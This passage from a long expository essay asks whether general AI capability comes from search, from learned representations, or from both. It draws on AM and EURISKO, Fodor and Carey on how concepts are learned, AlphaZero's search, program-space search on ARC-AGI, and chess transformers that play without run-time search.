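So when the search got stuck, a person redesigned the space. Lenat thought that heuristics could also guide a learner in changing its own representation. His model of how theories form includes this step, which is rarer than inventing heuristics. But in EURISKO he had engineered the crucial ties between language and subject himself, partly by design and partly by trial and error.

### What had AM really done?

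Whether Lisp deserves the credit depends on what AM did, which was hard to establish. In *AM*, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used the program to illustrate a general fault of AI research, that researchers build large, impressive programs without stating their theoretical content clearly. They found AM's techniques obscure because the thesis gave inconsistent accounts of how rules were stored and, at some important points, mentioned a "hack" without explaining it.

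In his reply, Lenat accepted their corrections about how AM stored its rules, and said that the 242 heuristics in the thesis corresponded to about 150 pieces of code, some very big. He also agreed with their moral, though he wished they had dissected somebody else's program. But he maintained that the control loop worked as he had described, and that the complications were all in the rules. He said the hacks contained knowledge about writing Lisp code, but none about mathematics or particular discoveries. He added that the obscure passages dealt with writing and testing tiny Lisp programs, which he considered a fundamental source of AM's power.

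That fits the second diagnosis well. It also means that much of what looks like reasoning about numbers in the printed run was program-writing with English phrases added. Even how AM found the primes is uncertain. Haase (1987), in a later paper also called *Discovery Systems*, says that AM found them by noticing that some factorisations are pairs, whereas in Lenat's printed run it counted divisors. Ritchie (1991) observed in *Learning from AM* that very little later work built on AM, which he attributed partly to the difficulty of replicating or extending what it did.

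Kenneth Haase, at MIT, reimplemented EURISKO and judged Lenat and Brown's analysis correct but incomplete. By Haase's count, multiplication was one small change away from AM's starting point and divisors were five changes away, so an exhaustive search would eventually have found both. He was impressed instead that AM turned numbers into a term that its later steps could use.

But CANONIZE, the operation that had made this possible, could not do it again. It recognised only a few ways lists can differ, such as the order of their elements. The rows of Ts it produced had none of these differences, so it had nothing further to work on. Haase reports that AM used it only once. A more general version might have grouped numbers by their remainders, which gives clock arithmetic, or grouped pairs of numbers into fractions. AM stopped close to both of these ideas.

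Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, complained in *Lenat's AM program* (1987) that nobody had tested any of these explanations. He counted three from Lenat alone. The third, which Lenat had just published with Edward Feigenbaum, was that such programs lack the huge stock of everyday knowledge people share. Dietterich suspected that all three were wrong, and that AM's ways of making concepts simply generated a space dense in interesting mathematics. He had some evidence from Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon, who had applied a set of concept-making operations by brute force, without altering the code inside any concept. Shen rediscovered addition, multiplication and square roots this way, then division and logarithms.

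If Dietterich was right, Lisp mattered less than Lenat thought, but search would still not be self-sufficient. Almost any search succeeds in a dense enough space, so the success is due to whoever chose the operations. Shen chose his when AM's discoveries had already been in print for a decade.

Lenat acted on his third explanation by turning to Cyc, an attempt to write down common-sense knowledge as explicit rules. In *Cyc*, an obituary for the project, Liu reports that it produced 30 million rules over four decades, using 200 million dollars and 2,000 person-years of work, and finds no evidence of general intelligence. Evidently, giving a machine a very large representation written by hand isn't enough either.

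### Descriptions prepared in advance

AM did at least create new terms. Many programs of the time only combined terms from descriptions that people had prepared for them. David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter criticized this practice in *High-Level Perception, Representation, and Analogy* (1992). They argued that understanding a situation requires picking out what matters from many details, and that programs that start from a finished description skip the hardest part.

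One of their targets was BACON, a program by Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and colleagues that rediscovered Kepler's third law of planetary motion. BACON received each planet's distance from the sun (D) and the time it takes to go round (P). If two quantities rise together, BACON tries their ratio, and if one rises while the other falls, it tries their product. It stops when the result is constant. With the Earth's distance and year as units, three planets are enough to show how this works:

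| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Saturn | 9.54 | 29.46 | 0.32 | 3.09 | 1.00 |

The program is given each planet's distance from the sun, D, and its orbital period, P. D and P rise together, so the program forms D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies it by D to get D²/P. That rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies those two terms and gets D³/P², which is the same for every planet. The program reaches the law in three steps, but Kepler was not given the right two variables to start with. He published the law in 1619, ten years after his first two, and had spent much of his career on a theory in which the five regular solids fix the spacing of the planets.

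Chalmers and his co-authors thought that describing a situation and comparing it with others have to happen together. Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell built Copycat, a program that solved puzzles about strings of letters, on that idea. If abc changes to abd, what should mrrjjj change to? Someone who reads the string letter by letter will say mrrjjk, and someone who reads it as three groups will say mrrkkk. But the groups have lengths 1, 2 and 3, which follow one another just as a, b and c do, so changing the last length to 4 gives mrrjjjj. Without abc to compare them with, there would be no reason to count the letters in each group.

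Kenneth Forbus, Dedre Gentner and colleagues, whose analogy program was also a target of the 1992 critique, replied in 1998 that Copycat's concepts were hand-made too, and only for one tiny world. They added that their program had also run on descriptions produced by other programs. The reply is fair, because although Copycat searches for a description and BACON does not, Copycat builds that description from a fixed set of terms such as "successor" and "group". So the critique is an argument against handing a program its description, but it leaves open whether a search could find one. Networks that learn features from raw photographs now do at least part of what was missing, according to the critique.

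### Fodor's argument

Fodor thought that the difficulty had nothing to do with how people write programs. In *The Language of Thought* (1975) and later work, he argued that nobody can learn a basic concept, for these reasons:

1. To learn a concept is to form hypotheses about what it applies to, and to test them against experience.
2. A learner can only test a hypothesis that it can represent, and it has to represent it with concepts that it already has.
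3. The correct hypothesis must pick out what the new concept picks out. A learner that can represent it therefore has the concept already, or has the parts from which to build it.
4. A basic concept has no parts. So a learner that can represent the correct hypothesis already has the concept, and did not learn it.

The toy world supports this. The learner arrived at "large, any colour, circle" by combining terms from its slots, and the trainer's answers could not have given it the term "circle".

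Few people would deny that infants start with some concepts. The argument became notorious because Fodor also held that most everyday concepts have no parts, noting that philosophers had long failed to define ordinary words. If "carburettor" is not a combination of simpler concepts, then it is basic, and nobody learns it. Fodor accepted this conclusion for many years. He meant that experience triggers the concept, much as the sight of its mother triggers imprinting in a duckling, not that babies think about carburettors.

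The first premise is easy to doubt. Eric Margolis and Stephen Laurence describe how a child might acquire the concept of a porcupine without defining it in terms of older concepts. The child sees a porcupine, remembers what it looks like, and assumes that other animals with the same inner nature, whatever that is, belong to the same kind. Fodor can refuse to call this learning, but then a concept may be unlearned in his sense without being innate. Gradient descent raises a similar doubt, because it changes a network's internal features directly, without requiring a hypothesis stated in terms of the old ones.

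### How children learn to count

Susan Carey, a developmental psychologist, answered Fodor in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009) with a detailed account of how children learn number words. Many two-year-olds can recite the first few by rote. They hand over one toy when asked for one, but grab a handful when asked for any other number. Some months later they understand "two", and some months after that "three". Then, fairly abruptly, they work out what counting is for and can produce any number they can count to.

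Carey calls the process bootstrapping. The words in the memorised list have an order before they have meanings, so they can act as placeholders. The child can also keep track of three or four objects without counting, which is enough to give the first few words a meaning. The child can then notice that the next word goes with one more object, and extend the pattern to the rest of the list. In Carey's view, the child can now think about exactly seven things, a number none of the starting systems could represent.

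Georges Rey, a philosopher, objects that a child who notices this pattern must already be able to think "one more", and that bootstrapping therefore assumes part of what it should explain. Lance Rips, Amber Bloomfield and Jennifer Asmuth point out that the first three number words also fit a system that starts again after some later number, like the hours on a clock, so Carey has to explain why children never settle on such a system.

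Steven Piantadosi, Joshua Tenenbaum and Noah Goodman built a model in 2012 that deals with the second problem. Their learner searches for programs that take a set of objects and return a number word. It starts with tests for sets of one, two and three, an operation that takes an object away, and another that gives the next word in the list. Programs can also call themselves. With little data, the best program handles only sets of one. As the data grow, longer programs do better, and eventually the best one answers "one" if the set has one object, and otherwise takes an object away, counts the rest, and answers with the next word. For three toys, it takes away two, answers "one" for the last, and then moves up the list twice to "three". A program that starts again after some number needs an extra clause, which doesn't improve its fit to the data.

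From the beginning, this learner could express every program it would later find, so Fodor's point holds for this model. The model does explain why a child would reach the right program after the others. Dechter (2018), in *Using the Language of Thought*, modelled the same stages with a different kind of representation. In a straightforward version of his model, the stages do not follow from what an ideal learner should conclude. But simulated learners that have to search for their theories can pass through all the stages, and he shows one that does. Children's stages may therefore reflect which ideas are easy to find more than which ideas a child can represent.

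### What a language can express and what a search can reach

In 2012, the cognitive scientist Amy Perfors distinguished a learner's latent hypothesis space, which contains everything it could represent in principle, from its explicit space, which contains the hypotheses it actually considers. Fodor's argument shows that testing hypotheses cannot enlarge the latent space, but it does not limit how the explicit space changes.

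A very large latent space can come from very little. In *The Computational Origin of Representation* (2021), Piantadosi uses combinatory logic, in which two operations suffice to build every computable function:

K x y = x

S f g x = (f x)(g x)

K takes two things and returns the first. S takes f, g and x, applies f to x and g to x, and then applies the first result to the second. In an "if", anything that always selects the first of two options can serve as "true", and anything that always selects the second can serve as "false". K and S can therefore represent both values, although neither operation has anything to do with truth. K selects the first option, and S K selects the second, because S K x y = (K y)(x y) = y. A learner that searches for combinations with the right behaviour can find both, and Piantadosi treats numbers and other structures in the same way.

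If a learner needs only S and K at birth, then calling all its concepts innate is like saying that the alphabet already contains every novel. Fodor would have rejected this argument, because Piantadosi's answer assumes that a structure gets the meaning "true" from its role among other structures, and Fodor spent much of his career denying that such roles determine meaning. But the question of what a system can learn to do doesn't depend on that dispute.

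A better vocabulary adds nothing to what a language can express, but it can shorten a search enormously, as Levin's method showed, and so let the search reach more. In *The Child as Hacker* (2020), Joshua Rule, Tenenbaum and Piantadosi compare children to programmers who keep reworking their code to make it more accurate, but also faster, clearer or easier to reuse. Reuse can make a large difference. On one set of tasks, a plain search through 150,000 expressions solved 3%. Dechter's program, which saves useful fragments as new terms (as DreamCoder later did), got closer to solving all of the tasks the more expressions it could examine in each round.

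Lisp can express every computable function, so AM's latent space contained remainders, fractions and "greater than" from the first task, and Fodor's limit never applied to it. AM stopped because its operations did not make those concepts reachable. To make heuristics reachable for EURISKO, Lenat redesigned the language himself.

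## The case that learned representations plus search produce general capability

Many researchers now think that training on data can supply the kind of representation that Lenat built by hand for EURISKO. They think that search then adapts this representation to each new case, and that training and search together are enough for general capability.

### Sutton's history of the field

Rich Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that take advantage of more computation are ultimately the most effective, by a large margin.

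In "The Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton argued that computing power keeps getting cheaper, but researchers tend to work as if the amount they have is fixed. Building human knowledge of a subject into a system usually helps within a single project. Over a longer period, the gains from that knowledge level off, and it gets in the way of methods that could use the extra computing power. In chess, Deep Blue's massive search outperformed programs that relied on human understanding of the game, and something similar happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook hand-made models of words and the vocal tract, and a similar change took place in computer vision.

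Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit. He thinks both put large amounts of computation to use, but he doesn't treat learning as a form of search. He wanted researchers to build in only the methods for discovering things, not the discoveries themselves. By that standard, Cyc's 30 million handwritten rules were a mistake from the beginning.

Sutton's history is hard to dispute, but in all of his cases someone can check the answers. For example, a game has a winner, and a recording has a correct transcript. So his cases are a poor guide to tasks where nobody can easily tell whether an answer is right. The winning methods also kept some human knowledge. Sutton mentions that vision networks still have convolution built in, which applies the same feature detector at every place in an image.

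### How AlphaZero improves its own guesses

AlphaZero combines learning and search so closely that each improves the other. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built it to learn chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go by playing against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a loop that works like this:

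1. A neural network takes a position and gives each legal move a probability. It also gives the position a value between −1, a certain loss, and +1, a certain win. At the start its weights are random, so these numbers are worthless.
2. The program searches by playing out 800 imagined continuations. Each one runs until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined. The network values that position, and the program adds the result to a running average for every move that led there.
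3. The program picks its actual move, favouring the moves that it explored most often.
4. When the game ends, the rules determine who won. Training then shifts the network's move probabilities towards the proportions in which the search explored the moves, and shifts its values towards the actual result.

The loop then starts again with the better network. What makes it work is the way the search divides its effort in the second step. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, gave the formula for AlphaGo Zero, an earlier program that played only Go. At each position, the search follows the move with the highest total of

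Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the move's average value so far, P is the probability that the network gave it, n is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the number of times it has tried all the moves from that position together. The constant c sets how adventurous the search is. Suppose that c is 1 and that the search has been through a position 100 times:

| Move | P | n | Q | c × P × √N / (1 + n) | Total |
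|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 80 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| B | 0.20 | 15 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| C | 0.10 | 5 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.47 |

The search tries C next, although the network assigned it a probability of only 10%. If C keeps turning out well, the search will eventually have explored it more often than A, and training will raise the network's probability for C in similar positions.

Lenat's first explanation of why AM stalled was that the program's concepts changed while its heuristics stayed the same. AlphaZero addresses this problem by continually revising its heuristics, which are the network's probabilities and values, using the results of the searches they guided. The search can do better than the network that guides it because it averages over many positions, and, as Silver and colleagues explain, the network's errors then tend to cancel out. Some continuations also reach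 the end of the game, where the program can use the exact score given by the rules instead of the network's estimate.

### How much the search adds

The Elo scale measures playing strength from the results of games, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about 75% of their games. Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 with search. Without search, the network played the move it considered most probable and was rated 3,055. That is close to the 3,144 of the first AlphaGo, which used search and had beaten the European champion in 2015.

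For AlphaZero at chess, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, ran a tournament on a different scale. AlphaZero rated 1,777 when it used only the network's move probabilities, 1,992 when it used only the values, and 2,470 with 400 simulated continuations per move. A gap of 693 points means that the searching version should take about 98% of the points against the version that plays the most probable move. (The same researchers also trained a chess network that plays at a high level without any search.)

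These comparisons probably understate what search contributes, because they remove it only after training. The network learned from millions of moves chosen by search, so it still benefits from those searches when it plays without one. The network matters just as much. Before AlphaZero, chess programs with this type of search were much weaker than conventional ones. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with about 70 million for Stockfish, a leading conventional program, yet it won 28 of their 100 games and drew the other 72.

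AlphaZero also provides a fairly direct test of Sutton's lesson. AlphaGo Zero was built to use the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board makes no difference, and the engineer's mirror images of cats relied on the same sort of fact. AlphaZero didn't use it, but still won 60 out of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. AlphaZero had trained on about 21 million games of Go and its opponent on 4.9 million, so the match doesn't isolate the effect of leaving out the fact, but extra computation does seem to have made up for it.

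### Three games, three networks

*Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, credits AlphaZero with first showing that a program can be both general and strong. Before AlphaZero, the strongest chess and shogi programs relied on methods specific to each game.

But only AlphaZero's method is general. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game from random weights, so nothing AlphaZero learned about chess helped it with shogi. People also wrote the description of each board and laid out the possible moves (4,672 for chess). AlphaZero was given the complete rules, which it used to work out the position after each move it considered during search and to recognise the end of the game.

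If the rules of chess changed so that pawns could no longer advance two squares on their first move, the search would follow the new rule immediately, because it uses the rules at every step. The network's probabilities and values would still come from the old game, and only further training would correct them. So the search adapts very well to new positions, but how far it adapts to a new task depends on how far the old estimates still apply.

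DeepMind's later program MuZero played these games about as well as AlphaZero without perfect rules for its search. It instead learned to predict the aspects of a move's consequences that the search used. But MuZero still received the result of each game. Hall wanted a system that could set up one focused search after another, whereas DeepMind's engineers set up all three of AlphaZero's searches.

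### Searching a learned space of programs

In a board game the possible answers are known in advance, so a better test of the position is a task where the system has to work out the rule itself. Macfarlane and Bonnet (2024) built the Latent Program Network, described in *Searching Latent Program Spaces*, for tasks where a system sees a few input-output pairs and has to produce the output for a new input. They tested it on ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks in which each task has a new rule, in this case for changing coloured grids.

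An ordinary program search needs a language in which to write its candidates, and people usually design that language for the task. An ordinary network needs no such language, but it produces its answer in one go and has no built-in way to correct itself when it misreads the examples. Macfarlane and Bonnet's network learns a space in which every point stands for a program. In the ARC-AGI version, a point is a list of 256 numbers. To solve a puzzle, the network goes through three stages:

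1. An encoder turns each example into a point and takes the average. This is the first guess at the rule.
2. The system checks how probable the decoder makes the correct outputs when it works from that point. It then moves the point a short way in the direction that makes them more probable, and repeats this many times.
3. The decoder applies the best point it has found to the new input.

The middle stage is gradient descent's mirror image, because it climbs towards a higher score instead of reducing an error. If z is the point, each step is

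z ← z + α × ∇ Σ log p(y | x, z)

where p(y | x, z) is the probability that the decoder gives to the correct output y for the input x, the sum runs over the examples, ∇ is the direction in which that sum rises fastest, and α is the step size. The network's weights stay fixed while this happens, so the system adjusts 256 numbers instead of 178 million.

During training, the system has to reproduce each example from the other examples of the same task. If the encoder saw the example itself, it could store the output in the point and learn nothing about the rule.

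Macfarlane and Bonnet first tried a simple task with a smaller network. The input is a black 10 × 10 grid with one blue pixel, and the rule is to paste a certain 4 × 4 pattern at that pixel. The network has to recover the pattern from the examples. They then moved on to ARC-AGI, where each system had two guesses per puzzle.

| Test | Without run-time steps | With run-time steps |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern task, familiar patterns | 8.6% | 99.5% |
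| Pattern task, unfamiliar patterns | 0.0% | 88.0% |
| ARC-AGI, familiar kinds of puzzle | 68.75% | 80.0% at best |
| ARC-AGI, unfamiliar puzzles | 7.75% | 15.5% |

The results on unfamiliar patterns are the best evidence here for combining learning with search. The encoder's first guess was useless, but a hundred steps of search usually led to the right pattern. The learned space therefore contained answers that the network could not have produced without search.

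Training also has to make that space easy to search. Trying 250 random points near the first guess solved only 10.2% of the familiar patterns, hardly better than not searching. The gradient works because nearby points give similar results, so the system can measure whether it is getting closer to the answer. Training seems to arrange the space so that this gradual improvement is possible. When Macfarlane and Bonnet trained the network without any search steps, it reached 67.5% after a hundred steps at run time, compared with 99.5% when training included a single search step.

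On unfamiliar ARC-AGI puzzles, more search soon stopped helping. The score was 15.25% with about 2 × 10¹³ operations, and a hundred times as much computation raised it to only 15.5%. With a large compute budget, adjusting all of a network's weights at run time did about equally well. Macfarlane and Bonnet blame the narrow range of programs in the training data. If they are right, either the space did not contain the rules of the unsolved puzzles or the search could not find them there, and more search could do little about either problem. Much larger language models have scored far higher on the same benchmark, using far more computation.

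### Heuristics from easier problems

People make plans about more than moves and grids. In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth (johnswentworth) asks how one mind can plan for so many different goals. He begins with a man whose recent tasks had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, dealing with neighbours' complaints at a party and getting books to other countries by Christmas.

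His answer is general-purpose search, a process that takes almost any goal from a broad range and returns a plan that achieves it. He noticed that many people took "search" to mean generating whole plans and discarding the bad ones, which would be hopelessly slow. Six decisions with ten options each make a million possible plans, but a planner that can settle the decisions one at a time considers only sixty options.

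Someone planning a trip to the grocery store works more like that, without ever comparing complete plans. Their calendar is nearly full and there are shops everywhere, so they look for a free hour first, then choose a shop near where they will be then. Frozen food has to go home quickly, so they favour an hour at the end of the day.

Such a planner needs heuristics for what to settle first and where to look. Wentworth's main example of how it could produce these itself is relaxing the problem, which means ignoring some constraints, solving the easier problem, and using the solution as a guide. In a maze, the walls are constraints. Without them, the shortest way to the exit is a straight line, so a square 3 metres west and 4 metres south of the exit is 5 metres away. Walls can't shorten a route, so the real one is at least that long. A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, adds this estimate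 for each square to the distance travelled to reach it, and explores the squares with the lowest totals first.

The straight-line trick works for any start and any exit. Likewise, checking the calendar first helps a busy person plan a holiday, a meeting or a workout. Wentworth argues that heuristics usually depend much more on the environment than on the goal, because the environment's constraints stay the same while goals change. This is the most useful part of his theory. A search needs strong biases to be efficient, and his argument explains how it can still serve many purposes, since the same biases suit different goals in the same world.

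His definition of search is less helpful. Oliver Sourbut objected in the comments that it seems broad enough to include the least-squares formula. Saying that people can plan for almost anything because they have general-purpose search also comes close to restating that they can, so the explanation has to come from the heuristics.

Relaxing a problem also requires a suitable way of describing it, which is why Leon Lang, another commenter, doubted that "relax the problem" is a clear instruction. A planner can't decide to ignore walls, or account for them later, without a concept of a wall, and one that doesn't know frozen food melts won't think of going straight home. So relaxation turns a good description of a problem into good heuristics, but it doesn't supply the description.

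Wentworth expected training to produce this kind of search in neural networks. He argued that training favours compact solutions and that one general planner takes up less room than many specialised ones. Ivan Vendrov agreed that relaxation gives a strong reason to expect something like A* inside trained systems, but he rejected the argument from compactness because, as he understood it, training favours small weights rather than short programs. He added that if most of a large model's weights were free to vary, engineers should be able to shrink the model by a factor of ten or a hundred, but in practice they managed about a factor of two. Lucius Bushnaq replied that a preference for small weights may be nearly the same as a preference for simplicity, and had unfinished mathematics suggesting this. Wentworth gave no example of a trained network in which anyone had found such a planner.

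He also said that a general problem-solver needs more than search and heuristics. It has to gather information, build and update its models of the world, and carry out its plans. Finding housing for 13 people, for example, is mostly a matter of gathering information about who has a spare room.

### Chollet's division of labour

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmark, thinks general intelligence needs two kinds of abstraction, according to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, which appeared before the benchmark's third version. One is recognising that things look or feel alike, which neural networks do well. The other is recognising that things have the same structure even when they look different, as programmers and mathematicians do. Chollet thinks networks are weak at this second kind.

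In the system he proposes, networks extract reusable pieces of program from large amounts of data and store them in a library. Faced with a new problem, a network suggests which pieces are likely to be useful, and a symbolic search assembles them into a program for that problem. When a solution contains a new and useful piece, the system adds it to the library. Chollet's laboratory, Ndea, is trying to build this. (Bonnet, of the Latent Program Network, works there, but that network's programs are points in a space and it keeps no library.)

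The search needs guidance because there are so many possible combinations. With a library of 100 pieces, there are 100⁵, or ten billion, sequences of five. If a network shortlists five pieces for each position, only 5⁵, or 3,125, sequences remain.

The shortlist also limits what the search can find. Suppose the right piece is on the shortlist nine times out of ten, independently for each place. All five pieces are then on their lists only 59% of the time, and otherwise the search tries all 3,125 programs and fails. A well-designed search would reserve some effort for unlikely pieces, as AlphaZero does for unlikely moves, but each added piece makes the search longer. Chollet's design therefore depends on whether a network's intuition is still good for problems unlike those it learned from, which are the problems he most wants to solve.

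### Familiar and unfamiliar programs

Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026) measured this in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, using a small domain where they knew exactly what the network was trained on. Their programs are formulas in one variable, x, that combine up to six operations from a list of nine, such as addition, division and sine. They generated all the usable programs, about 7 million. The network received 1,000 inputs with their outputs and had to write a program that reproduced every output.

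Two programs can differ in form (how their operations fit together) or in behaviour (the shape of the curve they draw). The researchers mapped the programs once by form and once by behaviour. On each map, they trained networks on programs from the central 80%, then tested them on other central programs and on programs from the outer 20%, which were of a kind the networks had never seen.

| What was new about the test programs | Familiar region | Unfamiliar region |
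|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, one attempt | 13.1% | 13.1% |
| Form, one attempt | 18.8% | 13.0% |
| Form, ten attempts | 41.6% | 30.5% |

The networks did as well on problems with new behaviour as on those with familiar behaviour, so they were not just recalling curves they had seen. But they solved nearly a third fewer problems when the forms were new. Larger networks did better on both familiar and new forms, but the gap remained, and each further gain of the same size required multiplying the computation. On tests unlike their training data, the networks were also more likely to solve problems that were closer to a training example.

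Voigt and colleagues conclude that transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, struggle badly with new forms. That seems a little strong, because the networks kept more than two thirds of their success rate. They were also tiny by current standards, with at most eight layers, and wrote each program without any intermediate reasoning. Still, the result suggests that a network's intuition doesn't carry over fully to programs of a new kind.

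They recommend adding a search to supply new structures, such as an evolutionary search over programs, but they did not test one. Their results for ten attempts give some indication of how a search might perform. Anyone with the 1,000 examples can run ten proposed programs and keep one that works. This is a very crude search, because no attempt uses the results of earlier ones. It more than doubled the success rate on both familiar and unfamiliar forms, but most of the gap between them remained. A search that takes its candidates from the network can't find programs that the network doesn't generate. An evolutionary search might find them, because it can change a program in ways that the network never would, but it would then lose much of the guidance that was supposed to keep the amount of computation manageable.

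A defender of learning plus search could reply that the answer is more varied training, and some evidence supports this. Networks trained on a mixture of forms and behaviours solved about 19% of the problems of each type, while networks trained for variety in behaviour alone fell to about 10% when the mixture of test problems changed. With enough variety, few problems would be far from something in the training data. Voigt and colleagues suspect that this is why large language models do so well on programming benchmarks, since a training set the size of the internet contains something close to almost any benchmark problem. They could not check this because the companies don't publish their training data. If they are right, much of what looks like general capability comes from the breadth of the training data, and a network trained on enough data may need very little search to solve a new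 problem.

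## The case that trained networks are general without searching at run time

If a network needs very little search to solve a new problem, it must have learned most of what it needs during training. Some researchers think trained networks usually work this way. In their view, training produces a policy, which is a fixed procedure that turns a situation directly into an answer. The network is general if its policy gives good answers across a wide enough range of situations. Much of the evidence comes from chess and a box-pushing puzzle called Sokoban, where researchers can check what a good search would have found.

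### Solving a problem or predicting its solution

Beren Millidge, in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, borrows two terms from statistics. Direct optimization works out the best answer afresh for each problem, as tree search does. Amortized optimization learns from many solved problems to predict the answer to the next one. If R(x, y) is the score of answer y to problem x, the difference is:

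Direct: for each new x, find the y that maximises R(x, y).

An amortized method finds weights θ once, so that f(xᵢ, θ) is close to the known solution yᵢ on many examples. It then uses f(x, θ) as the answer for each new x.

Amortizing computation means spreading it over many uses. For example, Ruoss and colleagues trained their chess network on 15.3 billion evaluations by Stockfish, each of which took the engine 50 milliseconds. One processor would have needed about 24 years to produce them. The trained network can value a move without such a search, so those 24 years of computation are spread over every move it values. Amos's *Tutorial on Amortized Optimization* says such methods can be many orders of magnitude faster than solving each problem separately.

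Given the rules of chess and enough computation, a tree search can find the best move even if nobody has ever played it. Extra computation only makes a trained policy better at predicting the solutions in its data. Millidge gives the example of asking a language model for a textbook from the year 2100. A perfect model of today's internet would produce today's speculation about what such a book might contain.

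But planning has worked best in narrow domains with known rules. It works much less well when there are very many possible actions, or when chance and hidden information matter, as they do in most of life. Millidge therefore guesses, though he is very uncertain, that general AI will be mostly amortized, with some direct optimization. He thinks people work this way too, acting automatically in familiar tasks and planning when a task is new and they have the energy.

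### Would training produce a search by itself?

A network could also learn to search internally without anyone programming it to. One reason to expect this is the compactness argument that Wentworth used, which Hubinger and colleagues had already made in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019).

Ivan Vendrov replied in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* (2022) that this argument leaves out the computation needed to run the search. A human programmer often wants the shortest program that solves the problem, even if it is slow. Gradient descent instead looks for the weights that get the best results within the number of steps, operations per step and memory set by the network's design. Any computation used for searching is then unavailable for running a better policy.

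When AlphaZero simulates 400 continuations for a move, it evaluates up to 400 positions and runs the whole network for each one. If a network of the same size had to examine 400 positions within a single pass, it could use only 1/400 of its computation on each.

Vendrov allowed for exceptions, such as randomly generated mazes. These have few regularities for a policy to exploit, so searching may be efficient compared with the alternatives. His argument also doesn't rule out networks that pursue goals in other ways, as a thermostat does when it compares the current temperature with the desired one.

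He later became substantially more inclined to expect an internal search because of Wentworth's argument about relaxing problems, which he added to his list of caveats. He also accepted that search can reuse the same procedure on smaller and smaller subproblems, but thought this would favour search only in recurrent networks, which apply the same layers repeatedly. Transformers don't normally do that within a single pass.

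Part of the disagreement was about what counts as search. Vendrov calls a process more search-like the more candidates it evaluates. People solving a hard problem evaluate perhaps a few dozen, so he considers human thought "not very search-like". Wentworth's broader definition counts the same thinking as search. Under the definition used here, evaluating a few dozen well-chosen candidates is still search if each result affects what the person tries next. So human intelligence shows that a system can be general while evaluating few candidates, but not that it can be general without searching.

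### A fixed number of layers

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agreed that networks are unlikely to search well internally, but drew the opposite conclusion about general intelligence. In *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?* (2020), he pointed out that engineers programmed AlphaZero to do tree search. A standard network that learned tree search on its own would have to use its parallel arithmetic to imitate a step-by-step computer, then run the search on that imitation. He guessed that this might be a million times less efficient than ordinary code.

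A transformer also has a fixed number of layers (96 in GPT-3), which limits how much processing it can do in one pass. But a person who can't find a camouflaged animal in a picture can keep looking for another minute, until the animal suddenly becomes visible.

Byrnes also argued that some problems are easy in one direction and very hard in the other. It is fairly easy to work out what happens if you differentiate both sides of an equation, but much harder to look at a theorem and say immediately what the first step of its proof should be. A network could learn to do the latter, but probably only from a large supply of proofs found by trial and error. This seems to be his best argument, because it applies however efficient the network is. A network that predicts solutions has to learn from existing ones, and for new kinds of problem somebody has to find them first.

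Byrnes had very low confidence in the essay when he wrote it, and in 2023 he added a note telling readers not to assume he still agreed with it. The limit on layers also applies only to a single pass, and language models now write thousands of words before they answer.

### Chess without search

Ruoss and colleagues tested how well a policy can play without search in chess, where search has always been important. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. They trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict these estimates. To play, the program picks the legal move that the network rates highest, without looking at any replies.

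| Player | Searches during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 270-million-weight transformer | No | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| Leela Chess Zero, values only | No | 2,418 | 95.9% |
| AlphaZero, 400 continuations | Yes | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move | Yes | 2,711 | 99.8% |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 continuations | Yes | 2,858 | 99.6% |

The transformer reached a rating of 2,895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against people on Lichess. It can't have memorised the puzzle answers, since only 1.33% of the positions were in its training data. So a network can play very strong chess without run-time search, although the strongest engines still use it. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, gained 440 points from search in this comparison.

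The transformer had a little help from search. In winning positions it often gave several moves an almost 100% chance of winning, and it could switch between ways of winning without finishing the game. When its top five moves all scored above 99%, the researchers had Stockfish confirm this and choose among them. This shouldn't affect the puzzle results much, if at all, but finishing won games is part of playing chess, so it matters for the rating against people.

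The larger problem is that the values came from a search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by the Leela team, describes the work of Ruoss and colleagues as distilling a search-based algorithm into a transformer. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) also relies on a teacher that searches, the newer Stockfish 17. These networks show that a policy can learn much of what a search finds and apply it to new positions, but they don't show that it could have reached the same level without a search to learn from.

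They are also specialists. The language model GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct is weaker at chess but is better evidence of generality, because it learned from text on many subjects. Given the whole game so far in written notation, it solved 66.5% of the same puzzles, compared with 56.1% for AlphaZero's move probabilities without search. It had a rating of 1,755 against other programs on Lichess. As this position predicts, one network trained on broad data learned a difficult skill to a respectable level.

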